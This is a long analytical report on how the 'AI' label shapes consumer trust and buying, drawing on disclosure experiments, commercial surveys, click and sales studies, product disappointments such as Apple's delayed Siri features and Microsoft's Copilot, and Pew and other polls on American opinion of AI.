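The wording of a disclosure also matters. Kerim, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Transparency*, compared "human made", "AI assisted" and "AI generated", and found that "AI generated" reduced an ad's perceived authenticity more than "AI assisted" did. In the experiments in *More Than Saying "It's AI"*, people liked an ad more when the disclosure made clear what AI had done. Three students at Linnaeus University in Sweden interviewed 18- to 30-year-olds, who called "fully AI-generated" ads cheap and lazy but were more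 willing to trust ads made "with AI assistance and human supervision". These results fit the effort explanation well, since human supervision shows that somebody made an effort.

At least one test found no penalty for AI labels. TV Technology's *Study* reports that researchers tried four kinds of label on video ads with 900 Americans. More people noticed that AI had made the ads, but no measure of the ads' performance fell. With at most 225 people per label, the test could have missed a small effect but should have caught a large one. The researchers concluded that disclosure does not threaten well-made ads. That conclusion suits the advertising industry, which New York and the European Union are requiring to disclose more.

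### An article "generated by ChatGPT"

The most careful experiment on AI-made content, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025), tested 3,861 British adults with a news article in mid-2024. They came from a panel that a survey company had recruited through randomly chosen postal addresses, so they were a probability sample, which lets researchers generalise from the results. Nearly all the other experiments here used people who had volunteered for surveys.

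All participants read the same article, laid out like a BBC News page, about universal basic income, a regular government payment to every adult. For half of them, the article ended with a small "AI" icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated it.

| What people rated | Scale | Effect of the AI label | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the article | 5 points | −0.163 | Very unlikely |
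| Interest in learning more about the policy | 4 points | −0.096 | Unlikely |
| Support for the policy | 5 points | −0.022 | Easily |
| Concern about misinformation in online news | 5 points | −0.014 | Easily |

The fall in perceived accuracy is real but small, equivalent to one reader in six rating the article a single point lower and the rest ignoring the label. The last row is the most relevant to the brand argument because it shows whether distrust spread beyond the labelled article. Readers trusted that article a little less, but they didn't become more worried about online news in general. A single article is limited exposure, though, and someone who reads AI text every day for a year might react differently.

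Wang and colleagues also told half the participants beforehand what generative AI is and that news organisations had started using it. They expected this to make people more suspicious of the label, but the accuracy penalty was 0.16 points smaller among those who read the explanation, which implies a fall of roughly 0.08 points for them and 0.24 for everyone else. More than half of the people who answered a question about generative AI had heard little or nothing about it, so some of the penalty was probably due to surprise. The label also named ChatGPT, so readers may have been judging that product rather than AI in general.

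### What people tell survey companies

Market research firms have asked about the label more bluntly. Captain's *Here's a Tip to Companies* describes a survey by Parks Associates, which studies the household technology market, that asked roughly 4,000 Americans whether they would be more or less likely to buy a product they liked if its advertising mentioned AI. Lab42 asked a similar question about advertising created by AI and published the answers in *Why AI-Created Advertising Can Hurt Purchase Likelihood*.

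| Survey | What the question was about | More likely to buy | No difference | Less likely to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parks Associates | A product that includes AI | 18% | 58% | 24% |
| Lab42 | Advertising created by AI | 15% | 44% | 41% |

People who would be put off by AI outnumber those who would be attracted by it by 6 percentage points for products and 26 for advertising. The two figures come from different firms, which surveyed different people at different times, so the difference is only suggestive. It is plausible, though, because AI in a product might do something for the buyer, while AI in an advertisement mainly saves the seller money.

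Age seems to affect responses to the two labels differently. Dooley, in *Why It's Better To Not Assume Customers Want AI*, reports that between 24% and 27% of the 18- to 44-year-olds in the Parks survey were more likely to buy a product with AI, and that people over 65 were the most likely to be put off, at 32%. Gartner (2026), by contrast, found that 57% of Generation Z and millennials thought generative AI had made the quality of available content worse, compared with 49% of American consumers overall. Gartner surveyed only 307 people, so even with a random sample the margin of error would be nearly six points for the 49% figure and wider for the younger group.

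A larger survey that Gartner (2026) ran in October 2025 has had more attention. Half of 1,539 American consumers said they would prefer to do business with brands that don't use generative AI in messages, advertising and other content. Axios' *The AI perception bubble* printed this figure right after the 57% figure, as if both came from the same survey. Its contrast between consumers and the industry is still striking, since 80% of public relations staff told the software company Muck Rack that they already used generative AI at work.

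The 2026 survey that most directly addresses AI as a marketing brand is by the Harris Poll, the 4As (a trade association of American advertising agencies) and Infillion, which sells advertising technology. Marketing Brew reports that more than two-thirds of consumers around the world saw AI as largely a "marketing ploy". About 78% thought it made ads feel less authentic, and the same share found brands "cringey" when they overused it.

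All of these organisations sell to companies that the results would worry. Gartner advises marketing departments, and it announced the smaller survey at its own marketing conference. Advertising agencies employ many of the people whose work AI might replace. Commercial surveys like these also usually use online panels that people sign up for, so their samples aren't random like the British one. None of this makes the answers wrong, and different firms got broadly similar ones, but I would trust the direction of the results more than the percentages.

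Jennifer Kent, who runs research at Parks Associates, said that AI features had tested "very, very well" before generative AI drew wide attention. If she is right, the label has gone from an asset to a slight liability in a few years, much as ".com" did. But this is one executive's summary, and "AI-enabled features" may have meant things like a thermostat that learns when people are at home.

### People who find AI magical

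*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports that people who knew less about AI were typically more willing to use it, both in data comparing countries and in six further studies. When the researchers asked other people to guess the result, most guessed wrong. Gursoy blames part of the resistance to AI on "fear of the unknown", which suggests the opposite, that people would like AI better if they knew more about it.

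Tully and colleagues ruled out the obvious explanations. People who knew less weren't more receptive because they thought AI more capable or more ethical, or because they were less afraid of its effect on humanity. They were more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seems to need a human mind, such as writing a poem. A person who knows that a language model predicts the next piece of text may still be impressed, but the trick looks less like magic. (People who know a lot about AI may also differ in other ways, like age or education, that affect how much they want to use it.)

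The AI label is most likely to raise expectations among people who know less about AI. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) notes that selling AI as magic may encourage people to adopt it but also lead them to overestimate what it can do. Most buyers in the other experiments seem to have expected less from a labelled product, so if disappointment is common, it probably affects a minority who saw AI as magical at the start, or people whose employer or school chose the product for them.

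### Two decades of experiments

In *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), marketing researchers pooled 440 results from 76,142 people. On average, responses to AI were slightly more negative than responses to a human doing the same task, by 0.21 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, about 58% of the people who rated the human would give a better rating than the average person who rated the AI.

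Reactions vary widely around the average. *Descriptive Statistics*, the results file that accompanies the analysis, gives a range of −1.20 to 0.78 for what a new experiment might find, from strong dislike to considerable enthusiasm. People disliked robots most (−0.83, though from only 13 results). They minded AI when the alternative was a human expert (−0.27), but not when it was an ordinary person (0.01).

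Cicek and colleagues found a fall in every experiment, although an experiment with about 100 people in each group would detect a true difference of 0.21 only about three times in ten. Perhaps "AI" does more damage on a product than in the average pooled study, or perhaps the comparison with "high tech" widened the gap. The studies also differ somewhat, because most of the pooled ones replaced a person with a machine rather than just adding a word to a description.

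The negative responses also shrank over time. In studies from 2015 to 2019, people's judgements of AI's competence and performance were 0.31 standard deviations worse than for humans, and their feelings about it were 0.60 worse. From 2020, people judged AI to be about as competent as humans (a gap of 0.02) but still liked it slightly less (0.17). These results suggest that AI's reputation has not steadily worsened, but the newest studies date from 2023, before much of the hostility that polls have recorded.

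### Clicks and sales

Researchers have also measured what people do. Anindya Ghose, Hyesoo Lee and colleagues compared ads made by human experts with ads AI had made from scratch. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* reports that the AI ads got up to 19% more clicks, but that clicks fell by 31.5% when the researchers told people AI had made the ad. If both figures apply to the same ad, for every 100 clicks on the human-made version, the AI version would get 119 without the label and about 82 with it. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports that ads also did worse when labeled "AI-edited".

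A much larger study, *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025), looked at ads that carried no label. It used data from Taboola, a company that places ads on news sites, covering 16 billion showings and 116 million clicks in the summer of 2023. Advertisers choose when to use AI, so a simple comparison would be unfair. The researchers therefore compared ads that one advertiser had launched for the same product on the same day, some with AI images and some without. Within the 1,186 such sets they found, AI images did about as well as human ones.

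The researchers then paid people to guess which images were AI-generated. The raters judged 41% of the AI images and 25% of the human-made ones to be likely or definitely AI.

| Who made the image | Click rate if it didn't look like AI | Click rate if it looked like AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.79% | 0.62% |
| A human | 0.67% | 0.55% |

Images that looked AI-made got fewer clicks whether a person or an AI had made them, so an advertiser who never used AI may still lose clicks. After allowing for differences between products and images, Exner and colleagues estimated that an AI image that looked entirely human-made got about a third more clicks than an image made by a person. Images that looked like AI tended to have intense colours, and some viewers may have found them garish without thinking about who made them. The AI tool in the study dates from 2023, and images from current tools are harder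 to recognise as AI.

More recently, INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* reported a test in a single Instagram campaign for one company that sells outdoor activities. AI-generated ads, which people checked before publication, got clicks from 0.98% of viewers, compared with 0.65% for a professional designer's ads.

People tell pollsters that they avoid AI-made advertising, yet they click on it at least as often as on other ads. They aren't necessarily being dishonest, because most can't tell when an ad is AI-made, and they do click less on ads that are labelled. A survey question shows everyone the label, while a person scrolling past an ad may never notice it. An experiment with two otherwise identical televisions also leaves people only the label to compare, whereas in a shop they can consider price, screen size and familiar brands. Even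 when asked only about the label, more than half of the people in the Parks survey said it would make no difference to them.

Saying you prefer brands that avoid AI is also easier than acting on that preference, which may mean paying more or giving up a better phone. Some people probably use questions about purchase intention to register disapproval of AI, much as they would in an opinion poll, so their answers reflect their attitude more than their buying plans.

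A seller might lose very few customers from a 31.5% fall in clicks if the people the label drove away were only curious. Among ads aimed at generating purchases, Exner and colleagues found no reliable difference between AI and human images in the share of clicks that led to a sale.

The best evidence on sales comes from a large online retailer. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports randomised experiments on seven uses of generative AI, some of which involved millions of shoppers. Some shoppers saw AI-written product descriptions alongside the human ones, and some got answers from a chatbot before buying. Prices stayed the same, and sales rose by between 0% and 16.3%, depending on the use. However, the experiments tested the effect of using AI, not of labelling it, and people who read a product description online rarely know, or ask, who wrote it.

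## When AI products fall short of their claims

The fourth link in the brand argument concerns what happens after the purchase, which sales figures like the online retailer's don't measure. Someone buys an AI product, or gets one from an employer or phone maker, and it does less than they had hoped. Their reaction depends partly on the product and partly on what they had hoped for.

### Satisfaction as a gap

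The marketing researcher Richard Oliver published the best-known account of how buyers make this judgement in 1980, after asking people about flu vaccination before and after the event. The theory is called expectation disconfirmation. In its simplest form:

satisfaction = performance − expectation

In an invented example, Ana and Ben buy the same AI email assistant, which saves each of them two hours a week. A friend had told Ana that it might save her an hour, so she saves an hour more than she expected. Ben had seen an advertisement promising five hours, so he saves three hours less than he expected. Ana recommends the assistant to her colleagues, while Ben cancels his subscription and complains about it online.

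Oliver's own model was a little kinder to advertisers, because expectations can also raise satisfaction directly. People who expect a good product tend to notice what is good about it. So:

satisfaction = a × expectation + b × (performance − expectation)

If a, the weight people give the promise, is 0.3 and b, the weight they give the gap, is 0.7, Ana scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.0 and Ben scores 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × (−3) = −0.6. Ben is still unhappier than Ana, but by much less than before. If a were larger than b, the exaggerated advertisement would have made him happier than her. Hype therefore backfires only when people care more about the gap than about the promise, and a very large gap is harder to overlook. In a 1973 experiment, Rolph Anderson found that people rated a ballpoint pen lower when its description was greatly exaggerated than when it was only somewhat exaggerated.

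The theory also complicates the brand argument. If most buyers expect less from a product with the AI label, as the experiments suggest, many should be pleasantly surprised when they try one.

People's expectations of a product come from last month's version as well as from advertising. If an assistant improves from 6 to 8 out of 10 while its users' expectations rise from 5 to 9, satisfaction (performance minus expectations) falls from +1 to −1.

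### From one product to the whole category

Ben might blame the assistant, the company that makes it, or AI in general. The last is called spillover, and research on brand scandals gives some idea of when it happens. In 2006 Michelle Roehm and Alice Tybout found that a scandal was more likely to damage a whole category when the brand at fault was typical of it and when the fault concerned something people associate with the category. They also found that a competitor could hurt itself by denying a problem nobody had suspected it of having.

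The effect appeared in real sales after the American toy recalls of 2007, many of them over lead paint. Seth Freedman, Melissa Kearney and Mara Lederman found that manufacturers that had recalled nothing also lost sales that Christmas. Parents had good reason to be wary because they couldn't test the paint themselves and many toys came from similar factories.

Buyers sometimes have good reason to distrust one AI product because another has failed. Many products run on the same few language models, so if one chatbot invents refund policies, another may do the same.

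People seem to generalise about AI more readily than about each other. In 13 experiments with 3,724 people, published in 2023, Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung studied reactions to mistakes in government services such as the allocation of benefits. Participants who learned that one AI system had made mistakes became more doubtful of another AI system, but they were less inclined to doubt another official after a human official made the mistakes. The researchers suggest that people think AI systems are more alike than humans are, as one would expect if a single name covers all of them.

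This is the best direct evidence for the fifth link, but the participants only read about government systems and hadn't bought or used anything. The documented cases of real product failures are messier, and people often blame the company.

### Apple's missing Siri

In June 2024 Apple demonstrated a new version of its voice assistant, Siri, that could answer questions using personal information and control apps. Apple advertised these abilities heavily when it launched the iPhone 16 that September, according to The Next Web's *Apple settles the consumer Siri lawsuit for $250m*. In March 2025 Apple announced that the features would be delayed and withdrew the advertisements (Tsai, 2026, *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*).

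iPhone buyers sued Apple over Siri features that "did not exist at the time, do not exist now", a phrase from the case quoted in CTV News' *Apple agrees to US$250M settlement over AI Siri claims*. The National Advertising Division, a US advertising watchdog, had concluded that Apple falsely suggested the new Siri was "available now". In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million without admitting wrongdoing. The features arrived with iOS 27 in September 2026, two years after the phones, according to Scribner's (2026) *Here's how iPhone users can get up to $95*.

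To claim, buyers must state that they expected the Siri features when they bought the phone and didn't get them, which is nearly the same as Oliver's theory. Payments start at $25 per phone and can rise to $95 or fall, depending on how many people claim. About 36 million owners are eligible, so if all of them claimed, each would get less than $7. If the lawyers took a quarter of the money, as one developer quoted by Tsai expects, the rest would cover $25 each for 7.5 million phones, or about one in five. Tsai, also a software developer, doesn't think $25 is much consolation for a phone that cost over $800, and points out that returning the phone months later doesn't help much if the buyer no longer has their old one.

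The reaction to the missing Siri features was aimed at Apple, and there is little sign that it spread to AI. Apple hadn't released the features, so users never saw them give wrong answers. The same phones could pass questions to ChatGPT, so their owners could see that the technology worked elsewhere. Apple reported record iPhone revenue for the last quarter of 2025, with the new Siri still missing. Either few people had bought the phone for its AI, or those who were disappointed stayed with Apple.

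Shareholders brought a separate case, still pending when Apple settled with the buyers. They allege that the same claims about Siri inflated the share price. If they are right, Apple's exaggeration misled both buyers and investors, the two groups the AI label is meant to impress.

### Copilot in everything

Microsoft has put its AI assistant, Copilot, into Windows and its Office programs, and has given it a dedicated key on new keyboards. In July 2026 Microsoft's marketing suggested that the Copilot button could "fix everything", which Allan (2026) called cringe marketing in *Microsoft suggests Copilot button can 'fix everything' and has 'main character energy'*.

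The boast was badly timed, because Microsoft had started removing Copilot buttons four months earlier. In Microsoft's *Our commitment to Windows quality* (2026), Pavan Davuluri, who runs Windows, promised to cut "unnecessary Copilot entry points", beginning with the Snipping Tool, Photos, Widgets and Notepad. The promise followed months of complaints about buggy updates and unwanted AI features, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Reduces Copilot Integrations in Windows 11* (2026). Miranda's *Microsoft recula con la IA en Windows 11* (2026) reported that in October the company was withdrawing eight more Copilot functions, this time from File Explorer.

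Davuluri's list of changes includes the Copilot buttons alongside a movable taskbar, fewer forced restarts and quieter notifications, so Microsoft apparently treated the buttons as clutter. Someone who opens Notepad to write a shopping list doesn't want an assistant there, however clever it is. *Microsoft veut moins de boutons Copilot dans Windows 11* (Claessens, 2026), a report from a trade show in Berlin, says that in September Microsoft wanted to build AI more deeply into Windows while showing fewer buttons. The company had therefore not concluded that people disliked the technology itself.

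Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that follows the company, concluded from the holiday season's results that AI features and "Copilot+" PCs had not affected sales of new Windows machines. This is more consistent with most shoppers ignoring the AI label than with the label driving them away.

Critics nicknamed Microsoft "Microslop", after "slop", a word for bad AI content. Early in 2026 Microsoft blocked the nickname on its official Copilot chat server, which caused a row that lasted for months. By September people could use the word there again, according to WinFuture's *Microslop* (2026).

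The dispute over Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel, is about how Microsoft presented subscribers' options rather than how well Copilot works. In October 2024 Microsoft added Copilot to Australians' home subscriptions and raised the annual price of the Personal plan from A$109 to A$159 and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. It told subscribers with automatic renewal that they could accept the new price or cancel. They could also move to a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, but they could find that option only by starting to cancel. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission alleges in *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* that this misled about 2.7 million people. Microsoft later apologised to Australian subscribers and offered refunds to those who switched to the Classic plan.

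Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a similar investigation in July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*). The CMA says in *Microsoft consumer protection enforcement case* that it has made no finding. Both regulators are asking what Microsoft told its customers about plans and prices, so neither case depends on how well Copilot works.

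### Chatbots that answer the phone

Customer-service chatbots can annoy people in both ways, by giving bad answers and by standing between a customer and a human being.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and in 2024 awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

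Journalists often cite the Air Canada chatbot case as an early AI failure. But Moffatt used the chatbot a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, so it was probably an older, simpler program. Hype also played no part in his disappointment, because the chatbot came with no grand promises and he only expected the airline's website to be right about its own fares.

In February 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, did the work of 700 full-time staff and satisfied customers as well as humans did. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It kept the chatbot, which still handled most enquiries.

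Customers seem to care a lot about being able to deal with a person. Gartner surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023, and 64% said they would rather companies didn't use AI in customer service. Their most common worry was that it would become harder to reach a person. Hale (2026), in *Survey claims brands which sound more "human" will get ahead*, reports a later survey in which people were happy to use AI for finding things, much as they use Google, but also wanted human contact.

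The same technology causes less trouble when customers don't deal with it directly. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 support workers whose software suggested replies while they chatted with customers. The workers resolved 15% more problems an hour, customers treated them more politely, and fewer asked to speak to a manager. The customers were still chatting with a person, and most probably didn't know AI was involved.

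### Slop

"Slop" means low-quality content made in bulk with AI. Merriam-Webster made it the word of the year for 2025. Slop fits Oliver's theory awkwardly, because most people who come across it never bought anything and had no expectations to disappoint. For example, someone looking at friends' photographs might come across an AI-generated picture of Jesus made of shrimp.

Advertising is an exception because a company's reputation is at stake. In late 2025 the fashion house Valentino posted a video, labelled as AI-generated, in which models emerged from handbags and human arms twisted into the company's logo. McDonald's in the Netherlands released an AI-made Christmas commercial full of burnt food and family rows. According to the textbook publisher McGraw Hill, viewers called the Valentino video cheap and unsettling and the McDonald's commercial sloppy and emotionally empty, and both companies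 withdrew them. Both said that people had contributed creatively, which did little to change opinions. In experiments, mentioning human involvement makes AI advertising more acceptable, but these companies offered it as an excuse to people who had already decided that the films looked careless.

The two films were notable because they went wrong, so they can't show how often AI advertising offends people.

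Mass-produced AI slop is harder to avoid than a bad commercial. The journalist Jason Koebler calls the result the "Zombie Internet", in which people and bots talk to each other and nobody is sure which is which. In 2024 he messaged 300 people who had commented on bizarre AI images on Facebook and got four replies. Many of the accounts may have been fake, though real people also rarely answer strangers. By 2026 Koebler was complaining about the effort of checking everything. Slop also damages human work, because readers who have been fooled several times start to suspect honest writers too.

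### Failed products and imposed ones

The table sorts these cases by what caused the complaint. The last column is a judgement.

| Case | What the company offered | What people complained about | Would better AI have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri on the iPhone 16 | An assistant that could use personal information and control apps | It arrived two years late | Yes |
| Air Canada's chatbot | Ordinary information about fares | It was wrong | Yes |
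| Klarna's assistant | Service as good as a human's | Lower quality, and no certainty of reaching a person | Partly |
| AI-made advertisements | A film for a well-known brand | It looked cheap and careless | Partly |
| Copilot in Windows | Help throughout the computer | Buttons nobody had asked for | Probably not |
| Copilot in Microsoft 365 | New features at a higher price | The price, and a cheaper plan that was hard to find | No |

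Expectation disconfirmation explains the first two rows well, but imposed products need another explanation. Psychologists offer reactance, the irritation people feel when someone takes away a choice they thought they had. A subscriber who never wanted Copilot isn't disappointed by its performance, and may never have opened it.

Bundling an AI product also changes who uses it. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 in every 100 Office users would gladly pay for an AI assistant. Sold separately, it would have 20 fairly satisfied customers. Bundled, it would have 100 users, 80 of whom didn't want it, and the average opinion of it would fall sharply even though the software is the same. Companies still have a financial reason to bundle, since it lets them raise the price for everyone and report a very large number of AI users to investors.

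As the technology improves, the complaints in the first two rows should gradually disappear, but complaints about Copilot could get worse, because a more capable assistant gives Microsoft a better reason to put it in more places.

### How products disappoint while models improve

AI models have improved faster than most forecasters expected. They have won gold medals in programming contests and helped make computer-checked progress on famous mathematical problems, yet they still make mistakes that a child wouldn't. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how often models make these mistakes, using 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

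The questions come in 136 groups of four similar versions. The researchers asked each model every question several times and calculated two main scores. The first is the chance that a single answer is right. The second is the chance that a model answers all four versions in a group correctly four times each, or sixteen correct answers in a row.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right all sixteen times |
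|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models answered an average of about 97% of questions correctly on a single try and 86% correctly on all 16 tries. If their mistakes had been spread randomly across the questions, only about 61% (0.97¹⁶) would have been answered correctly every time. The actual figure is higher because many of the mistakes came from questions that a model nearly always gets wrong.

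A model that failed one version of a question often answered the other three perfectly. Even though its mistakes are concentrated, this makes it hard for people to learn what the model is bad at and do that part themselves. Someone who sees an assistant count the mugs correctly in three pictures has little reason to check the fourth.

Even so, the best models outscore people on a single try at this test. Individual human testers, working without calculators or the internet, got about 91% of the original questions right. But people and models make different mistakes. In a larger set of candidate questions, the testers did best on pictures and worst on logic and arithmetic, while the models did the reverse. About three-quarters of the models' wrong answers were errors in reading an image. A person who can do advanced mathematics can nearly always count mugs, so users expect the same of software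 and are surprised when it fails.

The test exaggerates how often this happens in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if an earlier model had got it wrong at least once and the failure would look absurd. They started from mistakes that people had shared widely on social media, so the test is a good guide to the failures that people talk about.

The last row of the table suggests another reason for disappointment. News stories are about the strongest models, but a company that adds AI to a free app or a cheap subscription has good reason to choose a small, inexpensive one. It can also save money by setting a model to spend less effort on reasoning. When the researchers did this with Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency score fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. So a customer may read about a model that solves research problems and then use a much weaker one in a shopping app,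 with both labelled "AI".

Unpredictable mistakes also reduce the time companies save by using AI. Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours to write and eight hours to check properly, and that an AI system writes it correctly 97% of the time. Nobody knows in advance which 3% of reports are wrong, so an employee has to check every report and rewrite the wrong ones. The average time per report is then 8 + 0.03 × 10 = 8.3 hours, a saving of only 17%. A company that had planned to save nearly all ten hours would be badly disappointed, even though the system is very good. AI saves more time on work that is quick to check, such as code with automatic tests, which may be partly why coding tools sell so well.

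In *The state of AI in 2026*, published by the consultants McKinsey in August, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before, despite a year of rapid progress in the models. AI may still have been useful to the other 63%. Some may have spent what it saved them on the software itself, and if every company in an industry cuts its costs, competition tends to pass the benefit on to customers as lower prices. The figure also ignores the size of the effect, so the successful companies could be gaining much more than they did a year ago.

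### What users give as their reasons

The cases above are famous because they went badly. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) covers more ordinary experience, using 230,576 posts about generative AI from 39 Reddit communities between November 2022 and June 2025. Paid annotators read a sample and marked whether each post expressed trust or distrust, and why. An AI model then labelled the rest. On a test set, its labels matched the annotators' well for clear trust and clear distrust.

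About 31% of the posts expressed trust in AI, 26% expressed distrust, and 41% expressed neither. The writer's own experience of using AI was by far the most common reason for both trust and distrust, ahead of media reports, friends and general impressions of the technology. People who distrusted AI mentioned the companies responsible more often than people who trusted it.

The complaints were mostly about quality. Of the roughly 64,000 posts that expressed distrust, about 56,000 called AI unreliable and 42,000 called it incompetent, with many calling it both. Only about 10,000 suggested that it was malevolent. These proportions are rough because the AI labeller was much worse at recognising complaints about ethics than about performance, and may have missed some of the ethics complaints.

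This is the best evidence that disappointment with real products drives some of the distrust. But experience produced slightly more trust than distrust, so using AI doesn't generally put people off. The complaints often named a product. In one published example, someone asks why GPT-4 has stopped following simple instructions that had always worked. That person's expectations came from GPT-4's earlier performance.

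The sample favours the disappointment explanation. Many of the communities, such as r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI, are for people who use these products, so their posts tend to be about using them. People who avoid AI because they worry about their jobs or the environment are less likely to post there. The researchers found more distrust than trust in posts they attributed to the general public, and the opposite in posts they attributed to software developers and business leaders.

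## How public opinion about AI has changed since 2021

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, has asked Americans six times whether AI's growing role in everyday life leaves them mainly concerned, mainly excited, or equally both. Because Pew picks people at random and repeats the same question, its polls can show what the whole country thinks and whether that has changed, unlike complaints on Reddit, where people choose to post. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists the results.

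| When Pew asked | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose by 15 points over the whole period, and 14 of those came between December 2022 and August 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, two weeks before the first of these polls, so many respondents had probably not heard of it. By the following summer, the middle group had shrunk by ten points and the excited group by five. The concerned share has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The latest poll had a margin of error of 1.8 points, so differences that small could easily be chance.

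Given this timing, a series of bad products seems unlikely to have caused the rise in concern. Apple's missing Siri features, the extra Copilot buttons and most of the slop came after August 2023, when concern had already stopped rising. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 18% of American adults in 2023 said they had ever used ChatGPT. If disappointment with ChatGPT accounted for the whole 14-point rise, nearly four in five of ChatGPT's users would have had to turn against AI. Other products may have disappointed people too, but it's hard to see which ones could have disappointed that many in eight months.

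Pew changed the question after 2021. It had first asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", explaining that they are "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech. It later asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)" without the explanation. The change can't explain the big jump in concern, which came between two polls with identical wording. Concern rose by only one point when the wording changed. The new wording might explain a little of the early fall in excitement, from 18% to 15%.

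Pew's flat trend since 2023 seems to contradict the steep rise in negative views that Axios reported from YouGov surveys. The two pollsters ask different questions, and YouGov's respondents sign up to take surveys, while Pew recruits its panel at random. Pew's question measures the balance between concern and excitement, not the strength of either. Someone who was uneasy about AI in 2023 and is furious about it now would give Pew the same answer both times. Hostility may therefore have deepened among people who were already worried without changing Pew's results.

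### How the question changes the answer

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys from 2026 for the research website Our World in Data. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up to answer, and gave an example of how they can go wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its randomly selected panel the same question, 3% did.

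Besides Pew's June poll, Roser used surveys by Gallup and Bentley University (3,270 people in May), Quinnipiac University (1,397 by telephone in March), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (1,320 in June and July), and Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post (2,545 in October). In all five polls, more people viewed AI negatively than positively. People with strong views were especially likely to be negative. In the Ipsos poll, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

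The gap between negative and positive views depends heavily on whether people can choose a middle answer. Pew and Gallup both offer one, and in both polls only 9% gave the positive answer. Quinnipiac asks people to choose whether AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, or more good than harm. In March, 55% said more harm and 34% said more good. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives almost the same result for September, 53% to 34%.

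Pessimists outnumber optimists by nearly six to one in Pew's poll but by only about three to two in Quinnipiac's. The negative shares are almost identical, so the difference comes from the positive ones. This suggests that a middle answer mostly attracts people who would lean towards AI if pushed to choose. The comparison is rough because the questions differ in other ways, but a headline that only 9% of Americans are excited about AI probably makes the country sound more hostile than it is.

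The figures also depend on what the question is about. These are all from 2026:

| Poll | What it asked about | Negative answer | Positive answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | AI in daily life | 52% more concerned | 9% more excited | 37% equally both |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | AI's effect on society over 20 years | 40% negative | 16% positive | 31% equally both, 13% not sure |
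| Gottfried and colleagues, February | AI's effect on them personally over 20 years | 31% negative | 23% positive | 27% equally both, 19% not sure |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | How fast AI is advancing | 63% too quickly | 2% too slowly | 19% about right, 16% not sure |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Whether future AI could threaten human survival | 73% concerned | 25% not concerned | |

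People are gloomier about society than about themselves. The negative answers lead by 24 points for society and by only 8 for the respondent's own life. If opinion came mainly from people's own bad experiences with products, the personal question should get the worse answers. Most people can judge AI's effect on society only from the news and from other people, so this pattern fits a reputation that people pick up second-hand. (Both questions are about the next twenty years, though, so neither directly measures experience.)

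The question about speed produces the most lopsided result, partly because people who like AI can still want it to slow down. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC got a similar result in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both parties chose "too fast".

The 73% who worry about human survival combines 38% who were "very" concerned and 35% who were "somewhat" concerned. The question asked only about concern, so respondents could not express enthusiasm, and "somewhat concerned" is a natural choice for anyone who hasn't thought about it much. More people feared what humans might do with AI (52%) than what AI agents might do by themselves (33%). In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

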